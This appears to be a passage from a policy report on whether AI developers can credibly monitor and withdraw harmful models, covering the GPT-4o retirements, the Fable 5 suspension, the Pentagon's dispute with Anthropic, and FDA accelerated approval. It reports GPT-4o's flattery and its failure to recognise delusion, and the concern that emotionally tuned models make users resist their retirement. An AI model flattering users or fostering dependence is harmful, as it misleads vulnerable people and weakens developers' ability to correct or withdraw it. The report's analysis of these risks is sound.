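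Anthropic had never agreed to withdraw the model over a narrow jailbreak, and had said at launch that it expected people to find some, so its resistance doesn't show that it would break a monitoring promise. But it had not published a rule for which jailbreaks would be serious enough for a pause, so the two sides had to argue about the standard and the evidence at the same time, under a 90-minute deadline.

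### What withdrawal doesn't undo

Withdrawing a model stops it from doing more harm but doesn't reverse what it has already done. This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may have sent emails, bought goods, altered a database or published code. It may also have set up ordinary programs that run every night without the model, and these keep running after the developer cuts off access.

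A sudden shutdown can itself cause damage. When Fable 5 went offline, sessions in progress began to fail, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). An agent moving a company's customer records to a new database might delete each old record before checking the new one. If it loses its model halfway through, some records may be missing from both databases. Companies can guard against this by logging every change an agent makes, giving it passwords that expire when its session ends and requiring a person's approval for anything irreversible.

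Software that a model has written also stays in use after the model is withdrawn. If a developer withdraws a model because it writes insecure code, customers still have to find and repair the code it wrote for them. The developer can warn them, but its records may not go back far enough to show who received the faulty code.

### When the files are public

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published the weights of a group of language models called WizardLM-2. It took the files down about a day later, explaining that it had accidentally skipped a required test of how readily the models produced toxic text. By then other people had downloaded the files, and some put copies back online, as 404 Media reported at the time. Microsoft had not discovered any harm and only wanted to finish its tests, but it could no longer get the models back.

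The milder measures don't work on downloaded copies either. People who run a model on their own computers have no account for the developer to close and no limit on their requests. They can leave out the developer's filters, ignore its updates and retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. The developer can still remove its download page and ask hosting companies to stop offering the model. That probably reduces casual use but is unlikely to stop someone who already has the files and is determined to misuse the model.

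A model whose files have spread can also make other companies' models less safe. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, the weights of a powerful model leak, and people use it to write attacks on the filters of another company's hosted model. That company can't repair its filters fast enough, so it withdraws its model entirely. It decides against keeping access for trusted customers because the attackers might use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

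A promise to withdraw an open-weight model has close to zero credibility, however sincere the developer is. In the worked example, a developer with no credibility should wait for any conclusive test that ends before the model becomes obsolete.

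## Users who depend on a model

A model that has been on sale for a year may have many users who depend on it, unlike Fable 5 when Anthropic suspended it. Some grow attached to it as a friend or confidant. Others build their work around it, learning which prompts suit it and designing routines that assume its style. People can also lose a skill because the model does the task for them. For example, a doctor who lets software look for tumours may become worse at finding them.

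Users who are emotionally attached to a model may grieve when they lose it, and a more capable replacement may be little comfort. Users who have built work habits around the model have to rewrite prompts and check the new model's results, but only until their new routine works. Users who have lost a skill by relying on the model are worse off than if they had never used it, at least until they relearn the skill.

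These losses raise W, the developer's own cost of withdrawal, when users cancel their subscriptions or protest. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, so OpenAI would lose $24 million in revenue if 100,000 subscribers cancelled for a year. A public protest can also put off new customers. Loss of skill may hardly affect W, because the people it hurts, such as a doctor's patients, often don't know what software the doctor was using.

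### How GPT-4o left ChatGPT twice

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from May 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. OpenAI wanted to spare users from choosing among models and did not present the removal as a response to harm. Many users complained immediately.

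Reports differ on how quickly GPT-4o came back, partly because some date the promise to restore it rather than its return. Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on August 8 to restore it for Plus subscribers. That date is more reliable than the one in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, which is Sunday, August 10, because Willison copied Altman's message within minutes of its appearance. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reports that Plus subscribers got the model back over that weekend.

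On August 12 OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users, who no longer had to change a setting to see it. GPT-5 remained the model that ChatGPT used unless they chose another, so "default" in VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* refers only to GPT-4o's place in the menu. OpenAI reversed its decision to remove the model in about a day and finished restoring it in five days.

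Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people used for work, and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that customers were cancelling their subscriptions as well as complaining.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could select it, because the total apparently includes free users, who could not. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o until April 3 inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set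 up for particular tasks.

Reports also conflict on when outside developers lost access. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* gave February 16, while OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's own list of retirements, gives February 17. Both dates apply only to chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that had tracked the model in ChatGPT. Developers could still use other versions of GPT-4o, but not the one ChatGPT's users had known most recently. In August 2026, Wu found that the newest fixed version dated from November 2024.

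### Who protested, and why

Protesters posted on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 posts from 381 accounts, which were all the public English posts with that hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025, except advertisements and duplicates. Two researchers read every post and agreed on ten categories. They then sorted the posts separately, and a post counted in a category only if both had put it there.

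About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment, 13% showed practical dependence and 6% showed both. Some users had named the model, and one wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A user with a creative business called suddenly losing the model "a huge blow".

The 13% figure overstates the evidence of practical dependence. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were in the category for productivity and automation. Most of the other posts in the practical group apparently came from a category for feeling respected and understood by the model, which seems closer to attachment.

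Lai also looked at how users described losing the choice of model. Among 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half demanded rights such as choice or consent, compared with 15% of posts that used little or no such language. Those 31 posts were not clearly more likely to express grief. Lai cautions that the sample is too small to settle the matter, but the pattern suggests the way OpenAI removed the model provoked some of the anger.

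People who post under #keep4o already want to keep the model, so Lai's study can't show what share of ChatGPT's users were attached to it. The ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and people may exaggerate their feelings for an audience. The study also covered only one language on one network for nine days.

Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement, and only 11% mentioned personal support with tasks or a history of working together. Among posts that made a demand, about 1% asked for compensation or similar redress, so refunds would probably not have satisfied the protesters. Wu's preliminary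 checks on the sorting cover only the reasons, and compare GPT-4o mini's choices with one person's on 200 posts.

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so even 6,270 accounts were a tiny fraction of them. Most unhappy users never post, but this was still a small and unusually determined group. The group delayed GPT-4o's retirement by 190 days but did not prevent it. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February, and this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then it had warmer replacement models and fewer people were using GPT-4o, so withdrawal was easier.

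That is good evidence that a company can withdraw a model even when users are attached to it. But a delay of 190 days could do serious damage if the model were harmful. In the worked example with credibility at 0.9, early release lost its advantage after 3.3 months, and 190 days is almost twice that. OpenAI might have resisted the protest in August if it had removed the model for safety reasons, but we can't tell from this episode.

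### When users are attached to the fault

OpenAI had rolled back an especially flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but the version that remained was still very agreeable. Shortly before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", as Willison noted. Later in August, after GPT-4o had returned, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed the model to foster psychological dependence. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions.

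Users who protested the withdrawal of GPT-4o often described it as warm, patient and non-judgemental, and some wrote that it had helped them through depression. A chatbot that rarely contradicts anyone can comfort a lonely person, but it can also confirm a delusion. Users who are attached to a model's agreeable manner may feel that fixing it is a loss, so the people most exposed to the harm may resist withdrawal the most.

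*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, cites a researcher who considers it a safety problem in itself that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, warns that developers may keep older models with known weaknesses available to avoid a backlash.

Warmth and flattery are different, though, so a developer might be able to keep a model's warmth without its flattery. OpenAI tried this with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers are. But it can't rebuild GPT-4o's exact character in a safer form. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, an OpenAI developer said that random factors in each training run affect a model's personality.

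OpenAI also tried a milder measure than withdrawal. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. GPT-4o remained available for everything else, but the switching replaced it in the conversations that attached users valued most. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 21% objected to switching, filters or similar changes to the model's behaviour, and another 13% objected to people who portrayed GPT-4o's users as addicted or deluded, or otherwise dismissed them. Citing safety might therefore have done little to calm the protest, because many of these users did not accept that the model was harming them.

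Removing a model abruptly can itself harm users. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out that ChatGPT should be more careful with personal advice, but that people who already rely on it for advice could suffer if it suddenly stopped giving it. The columnist at Platformer argued that developers should give several months' notice unless a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm. Users' dependence is a strong reason to help them through a withdrawal, but a weaker reason to postpone it indefinitely, since more users may become dependent in the meantime.

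### What happens when people lose an AI tool

Replika, an app that offers an artificial companion, removed erotic role-play in February 2023 and restored it for existing customers the following month. A case study by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues, which Lai summarises, found that users experienced the removal as their companion's death and felt betrayed. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that users who felt their companion had lost its identity tended to mourn it and to value the new version less. In both the Replika and GPT-4o cases, the company quickly reversed the change for paying or established customers, although most ChatGPT users, unlike Replika's, had not chosen a product designed for companionship.

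The best early evidence on work habits comes from Italy, where the data protection authority's intervention made ChatGPT unavailable for about four weeks in April 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare the output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around internet blocks. Their later analysis, with many more programmers, found smaller effects. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. ChatGPT was a few months old then and far less capable than current models, so programmers would probably find it harder to do without one today.

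Some doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the large bowel with a camera, use AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. In a Polish study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for lost skills among these doctors when they worked without the software. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that four clinics introduced it in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. Budzyń's team compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

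Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of their unassisted examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study doesn't establish that the software caused the fall. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the clinics' total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, so tiredness could explain some of the change. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have searched less carefully on days without the software,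 a habit they might quickly correct if they lost the software permanently.

A later Norwegian trial comes closer to a real withdrawal, because its doctors worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and counted those in which the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres. Six experienced doctors found such a growth in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between individual doctors, the researchers found no clear gain or loss of skill in either group.

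For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise, although this range doesn't account for differences between patients. The Polish researchers' central estimate was a 31% fall. A loss that large therefore looks unlikely among the Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one remains possible. The two teams studied different software and measured different growths, so the Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one, but it does make a large and lasting loss of skill less plausible.

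If such a loss did occur, withdrawing a tool would lower performance by more than the tool had raised it. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. If a hospital gained those 8 points and its doctors' unassisted rate also fell by the 6 points in the Polish study, withdrawal would lower detection by 14 points.

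### Making withdrawal easier for users

Notice that a model will be withdrawn gives people time to test another, move their work and get used to the change. OpenAI's notice periods have varied widely, according to its *Model Release Notes* and its lists of API retirements.

| What OpenAI retired | Announcement | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
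| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, final retirement | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 days |
| Some image models in the API | June 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 182 days |

Altman had promised GPT-4o's users "plenty of notice", but they got 15 days. OpenAI could reply that users had known since August that it might withdraw the model, because Altman had said usage would determine how long to support it. Promising a fixed number of days would have avoided this dispute. Notice doesn't prevent grief, however. Anthropic gave about two months' notice before shutting down some Claude 3 models in 2025, and Platformer reports that roughly 200 people still attended a mock funeral in San Francisco.

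Giving users notice also keeps a harmful model in use for longer. Suppose that a sudden withdrawal would do users 200 units of harm, and that each month of notice halves this harm. If the model does 20 units of harm a month, three months' notice is best, because it reduces the total harm from 200 units to 85, of which 60 come from keeping the model in use. If the model does 100 units of harm a month, as in the worked example, a month's notice spares users 100 units but allows another 100, so the total stays the same. If the model does more harm than that, immediate withdrawal is best.

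A developer can avoid much of this conflict by preparing a replacement before it needs one. If a ready alternative halved the harm that sudden withdrawal does to users, it would help them as much as a month's notice without leaving the harmful model in service. The developer could run the alternative alongside the main model from the start and encourage customers to try their most important tasks on it. It could also let users export their conversations and saved instructions. Both measures should work well for people who have built work habits around the model.

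They would help attached users less. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on a different service, but others regarded theirs as dead. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Continued access makes little sense if the old model is dangerous, but a developer could still offer an archive and warn users from the start that any model may be withdrawn.

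Hospitals can protect against lost skill by having doctors regularly work without the software and by tracking how many growths each doctor finds. Zhou's hospital already monitors individual detection rates and helps doctors whose rates are low. If it recorded assisted and unassisted examinations separately, the hospital would know in advance how well its doctors could manage without the software.

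## Products and institutions built on a model

A person who loses a favourite chatbot can try another the same day, but a company that has built a product on a model has to find every program that calls the model, check that a replacement gives acceptable results and sometimes get new approval from a regulator or client. Its *switching cost* is what it spends on this work. The higher customers' switching costs are, the more damage a developer does by withdrawing a model suddenly, and the more reason those customers have to oppose the withdrawal.

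### How a model becomes embedded

An imaginary insurer that uses a model to read claims might come to depend on it in these stages:

1. Its programmers write the model's name into their software and adjust their prompts until the answers come out right. One prompt might include a sentence that stops this particular model from guessing missing dates. Another model might react to the same sentence by rejecting every claim without a date.
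2. They test the system on several hundred old claims. They then decide which answers a person must check, given the mistakes this model tends to make.
3. They *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on the insurer's own claims. This changes one model's weights, so the insurer would have to repeat the training for another model.
4. The insurer's security staff and auditors approve the system, and perhaps a regulator does too. Their approval may cover only the version they examined.
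5. The insurer signs contracts that promise its clients a decision within an hour.
6. Claims handlers learn which of the model's answers to distrust, and the insurer moves the people who used to read claims to other work.

The insurer could change the model's name and the prompts in an afternoon, but a new approval might take months, and experienced claims readers are hard to replace quickly. Some of its preparation still makes switching easier, because it can test a new model equally well on the old claims and can reuse its training examples if the new model's developer allows fine-tuning.

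A company can also depend on a model without knowing it, when a supplier has built it into software the company bought. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises companies to ask their suppliers which models their products contain and whether they have tested a substitute.

### Why customers stay with a worse product

In *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey of research on switching costs, the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer describe how sellers offer new customers a bargain and charge them more once leaving has become difficult.

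Lock-in can also keep customers with a product that turns out to be harmful. Suppose a faulty model costs a business customer $5,000 a month and other people $50,000 a month, and switching would cost the customer $200,000. If the model has 24 months left, the customer loses less by staying ($120,000), so it stays, and other people lose $1.2 million. The customer would also have a financial reason to oppose withdrawal.

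Adoption can reinforce itself as well. W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies that both become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose half the customers prefer model A by 10 units, half prefer model B by 10 units, and each new customer makes the model they choose worth 0.1 units more to everyone. Once A leads by more than 100 customers, even those who prefer B choose A, so A's lead can only grow. One of the models will eventually get that far ahead, after about 10,000 customers on average. It may win only because more of the customers who preferred it happened to arrive early.

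A popular AI model benefits from more compatible tools, more published advice and more job applicants who know how to use it. But new models appear every few months and many tools let customers choose among several, so customers are probably more locked in to a developer's family of models than to any one version. That makes a single faulty version easier to withdraw than a whole family.

### What happened downstream when Fable 5 went offline

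How the June 2026 suspension affected customers depended largely on the companies that gave them access to Anthropic's models. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from every form of Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept offering other Claude models, including Opus 4.8. Copilot's business customers could use Fable 5 only if an administrator had turned it on and accepted Anthropic's 30-day storage of prompts, so many had probably not started using it.

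Netlify, which hosts websites, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to AI models. According to a copy of its status notice in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), about six and a half hours after Fable 5 went offline, Netlify warned on June 13 that requests to the model were failing. It marked the incident resolved two days later, but Anthropic didn't restore the model until July 1, so status notices like this one are a poor guide to how long a suspension lasted.

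Anthropic's API did not automatically move requests to another model. Willison received an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, but a program with no instructions for handling the error would have stopped working. Some intermediaries made the switch for their customers. Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it rerouted every agent and workflow from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 returned, those agents and workflows stayed on Opus 4.8 unless customers switched them back. Cosmic reported no downtime, but that doesn't establish that the agents worked as well on the older model.

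Few companies depended on Fable 5 yet, but Forrester recommended that companies prepare for later suspensions. It advised them to list every process tied to a single model, test substitutes in advance, and put a layer of software between their products and the models so that they can redirect requests to another model. It also warned that redirecting requests takes some redesign because models behave differently.

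The evidence that companies added second suppliers is weaker than the headlines suggest. Marchandon reported for Reuters, in *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, that the suspension was pushing large European companies to use more suppliers. But the executives interviewed from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the software company ChapsVision said they already used several. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* describes a similar push among banks outside the United States, partly because of rising costs.

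Other companies had no good substitute. Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken seriously the possibility of an American cut-off (*‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, 2026). Birchall also cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of British organisations said cost and performance outweighed concerns about relying on foreign technology.

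A second supplier is useful only if the same event won't remove both. A European company that used Claude and ChatGPT would have lost both if the US government had restricted all advanced American models. That risk makes open-weight models attractive, and Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, suggested that the suspension could increase the influence of Chinese ones. Orange told Marchandon that Europe needed an AI service that would "never be switched off on a whim". A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has such a service, but the developer can't withdraw that model even if it proves dangerous. A withdrawal that looks arbitrary to customers could therefore lead some of them to switch to models that a promise to monitor and withdraw can't cover.

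### Replacements and the credibility of the promise

If customers can easily replace a model, they lose less when its developer withdraws it. The developer may also lose less, which would make its promise more credible. In the earlier example, a developer weighed withdrawal against an expected penalty of $40 million. Half its customers left for a rival, and for about 13 months withdrawal cost more than the penalty. If the developer had kept an older model ready and only a fifth of its customers had left, withdrawal would have cost at most about $29 million, and the developer would have kept its promise throughout. The same is true for any loss of less than about 28% of customers.

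That argument depends on whose model the customers move to. If they all had a second supplier and moved to it permanently, the cost of withdrawal would peak at $144 million. Second suppliers protect customers and make it easier for a government to order a withdrawal, but they can make a developer less willing to withdraw a model voluntarily. A fallback strengthens the developer's promise most when the developer provides it, as long as similar training data haven't caused the same fault in both models.

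### Where the fallback is poor

Agents that work alone for long periods are especially hard to move to a weaker model, because small differences in reliability accumulate. Suppose a task has 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 82% of such tasks, but a model with 99.5% reliability per step completes only 37%. The same difference would barely affect a customer-service chatbot that answers one question at a time. An automatic fallback to the weaker model could leave an agent running but failing most of its tasks, which might be worse than an error message that someone notices.

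In regulated work, a capable substitute for a withdrawn model may exist but lack approval. A hospital or bank could have a second model approved in advance, but it would have to pay for two approvals and repeat the approval process whenever either model changed. Sometimes the only safe fallback is trained staff, and the institution has to keep paying them while the model does most of their work.

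These customers may also be the ones whose model could do the most harm. O'Brien and colleagues proposed an emergency plan that would leave safety-critical customers on the faulty model while everyone else moved to an older one. That is sensible if a sudden interruption would be more dangerous than the fault, but it means the promise offers the least protection where mistakes are most serious. A developer could reasonably release a model early for ordinary uses and keep it out of safety-critical ones until each customer has tested a fallback.

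An institution may also keep routines that it built around a model after withdrawing it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that staff may go on using the model's categories and thresholds, and that its past judgements may remain in the records as though they were facts. The evidence for this is uneven. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool that penalised women, but Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has documented whether it influenced the company's recruiters afterwards. The case of the Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm is better documented. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and in 2021, after the system was gone, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. This mainly shows that harm outlasts a system, not that staff keep following its routines. An institution that records which decisions a model influenced will find it much easier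 to review them later.

### Notice periods and urgent withdrawal

Developers regularly retire old models, and the notice they give indicates how long customers may need to switch models in an orderly way. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Users of Claude 3 Opus got 189 days, but since December 2025 Anthropic has given 60 to 62 days each time.

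Customers who reach a model through another company may get less notice. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026) gave Copilot users 11 days and warned that administrators might first have to enable the suggested replacement. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers several developers' models, normally emails customers 14 days ahead, though it may follow the developer's timetable. Some customers must also replace the model themselves. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of its automation software that any routine still using a retired model would fail until they chose another.

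Notice periods designed for routine retirement are too long for a dangerous model. In the worked example, early release loses its advantage after about 3.3 months. A developer that took two months to detect the harm and then gave 60 days' notice would take about four months to withdraw the model. Developers' contracts should therefore let them suspend a harmful model immediately and require their cloud partners to do the same, even where those partners set their own retirement dates.

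A model's retirement date does not guarantee that it will be available until then. Anthropic lists Fable 5's retirement date as no earlier than June 9, 2027, but customers lost access to the model for more than 18 days in 2026. A customer that needs 60 days to change models but might get only an hour's notice has to do most of the work beforehand. Developers could help customers test their fallbacks by scheduling brief, announced interruptions, which software companies call *brownouts*.

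### The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude

The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, spent much of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic over Claude, a model its staff had come to rely on. Claude was the first AI model on the military's classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and it refused. On March 3 he designated Claude a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

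Removing Claude involved much the same practical work as a withdrawal for safety, although nobody had found a new fault in it. Estimates of how long this would take varied widely. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosts Claude on classified networks, said that swapping the model itself was simple. *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* cites sources who expected it to take three months or longer before the military again had such a powerful tool on those networks. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. These estimates cover different tasks, from installing a model to approving everything around it, so they may all be right.

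Palantir faced rebuilding parts of Maven, its software for intelligence analysis and targeting, because it contained prompts and workflows made with Claude. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others deliberately delayed the switch away from Claude, and a technology chief at one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping that Anthropic and the Department of War would settle. Reuters' sources said the military was still using Claude during the conflict with Iran. The department had also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, a contradiction that the company raised in court, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer that tries to withdraw a harmful model should expect similar delays from any customer that finds the model hard to replace.

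The period just after switching models may carry its own risks. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that staff had learned to look for the mistakes Claude tends to make. They might keep checking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones.

### When a customer objects to the developer's control

On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's case relied partly on Anthropic's power to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Officials also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made them worry that the company might stop its software from working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Stanciuc (2026)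 adds in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once prevented it from doing what government users asked.

Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic still shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the military couldn't rely on systems "trapped in amber". They held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive, though they did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deceptive sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces restrictions on how customers use its product.

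If Anthropic had no way to switch off the military's copy of Claude, it could not have withdrawn a harmful model from one of its most important customers. Giving up that ability was not enough for the military, which also objected to Anthropic's influence over future versions. Developers that want military contracts now have a reason to keep less control over their models, but they need that control to fulfil a promise to monitor and withdraw them.

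In March, the US government treated the possibility that Anthropic might disable its software as a danger, but in June it issued the order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for everyone. These positions are compatible if the government's real concern is who decides when to disable a model, but a developer can hardly design a single shutdown mechanism that satisfies both.

The ruling concerns only a 2018 law on federal purchasing, which private companies can't use against their suppliers. In August a federal court in California had set aside a separate designation under another law, and the judge called the government's supporting record "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive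 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

Whatever the courts decide, a large customer has a legitimate interest in knowing when its supplier can disable a system it relies on. A contract could limit withdrawal to listed faults, such as a security failure shown by testing, and exclude disagreements about policy. It could also require an independent expert with the necessary security clearance to confirm the fault. If the customer insists on controlling withdrawal itself, it should also take responsibility for monitoring the model and reporting harm, because the developer can no longer do either.

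## Medicines approved early in return for later trials

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had an *accelerated approval* programme, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness on early evidence. In return, the company must promise to complete a *confirmatory trial*, which tests whether the drug helps patients. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug. The programme has run long enough to show whether companies keep this promise once a drug is earning money.

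### Approval on a stand-in for the benefit

A drug maker normally has to show that its drug improves how patients feel, function or survive, which can take years. For accelerated approval, it can rely on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement used in place of the benefit, such as a laboratory result or the size of a tumour on a scan. Researchers can see within months whether tumours shrink, but they can't tell whether patients live longer until many have died.

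According to FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), the surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Because of that uncertainty, the programme covers only serious conditions, and generally only drugs that offer something existing treatments don't. A surrogate can mislead, since a tumour may shrink without the patient living longer. Thumbs-up ratings can mislead in the same way, and training on them led GPT-4o to flatter its users.

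The company must pursue its trial diligently, on a timetable agreed with the FDA. The law firm Cooley (2023) lists the grounds for withdrawal, which include a failed trial, misleading advertising and neglect of the trial by the company. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, sets out the procedure that applied until the end of 2022. After the FDA's drug centre sent a notice, the company had 15 days to request a hearing and 30 more to submit its evidence. A panel of outside experts gave advice at the hearing, and the agency's leadership then decided. Under the law, the FDA "may" withdraw the drug, so it has a choice even when the failure is undisputed.

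### How well companies have kept the promise

In September 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, reviewed the 278 drug applications that had received accelerated approval by the end of 2021. Its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 104 had unfinished trials, and that 35 of those had at least one trial past its original deadline. Four had trials that were five to nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials. According to BioPharma Dive, common causes of delay were changes in standard treatment and in who owned the drug.

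Many of the unfinished trials were recent, so older approvals are a fairer test. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* covers 111 approvals from the programme's first two decades. Of these, 88 became full approvals, 18 (about one in six) were withdrawn, and five still awaited a result. Companies and the FDA eventually settled nearly all the early cases, but most approvals in the first decade were for infectious diseases, especially HIV, whereas 83% of those from 2012 to 2021 were for cancer.

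Full approval doesn't always mean that a drug helps patients live longer or better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 129 uses of cancer drugs that entered the programme between 2013 and 2023. For 46 of them, at least five years had passed since approval. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a summary by the American Association for Cancer Research, gives the results for those 46:

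| Outcome after at least five years | Share of the 46 uses |
|---|---|
| Converted to full approval | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 22% |
| Trial still under way | 15% |
| Benefit to patients shown, whatever the drug's status | 43% |

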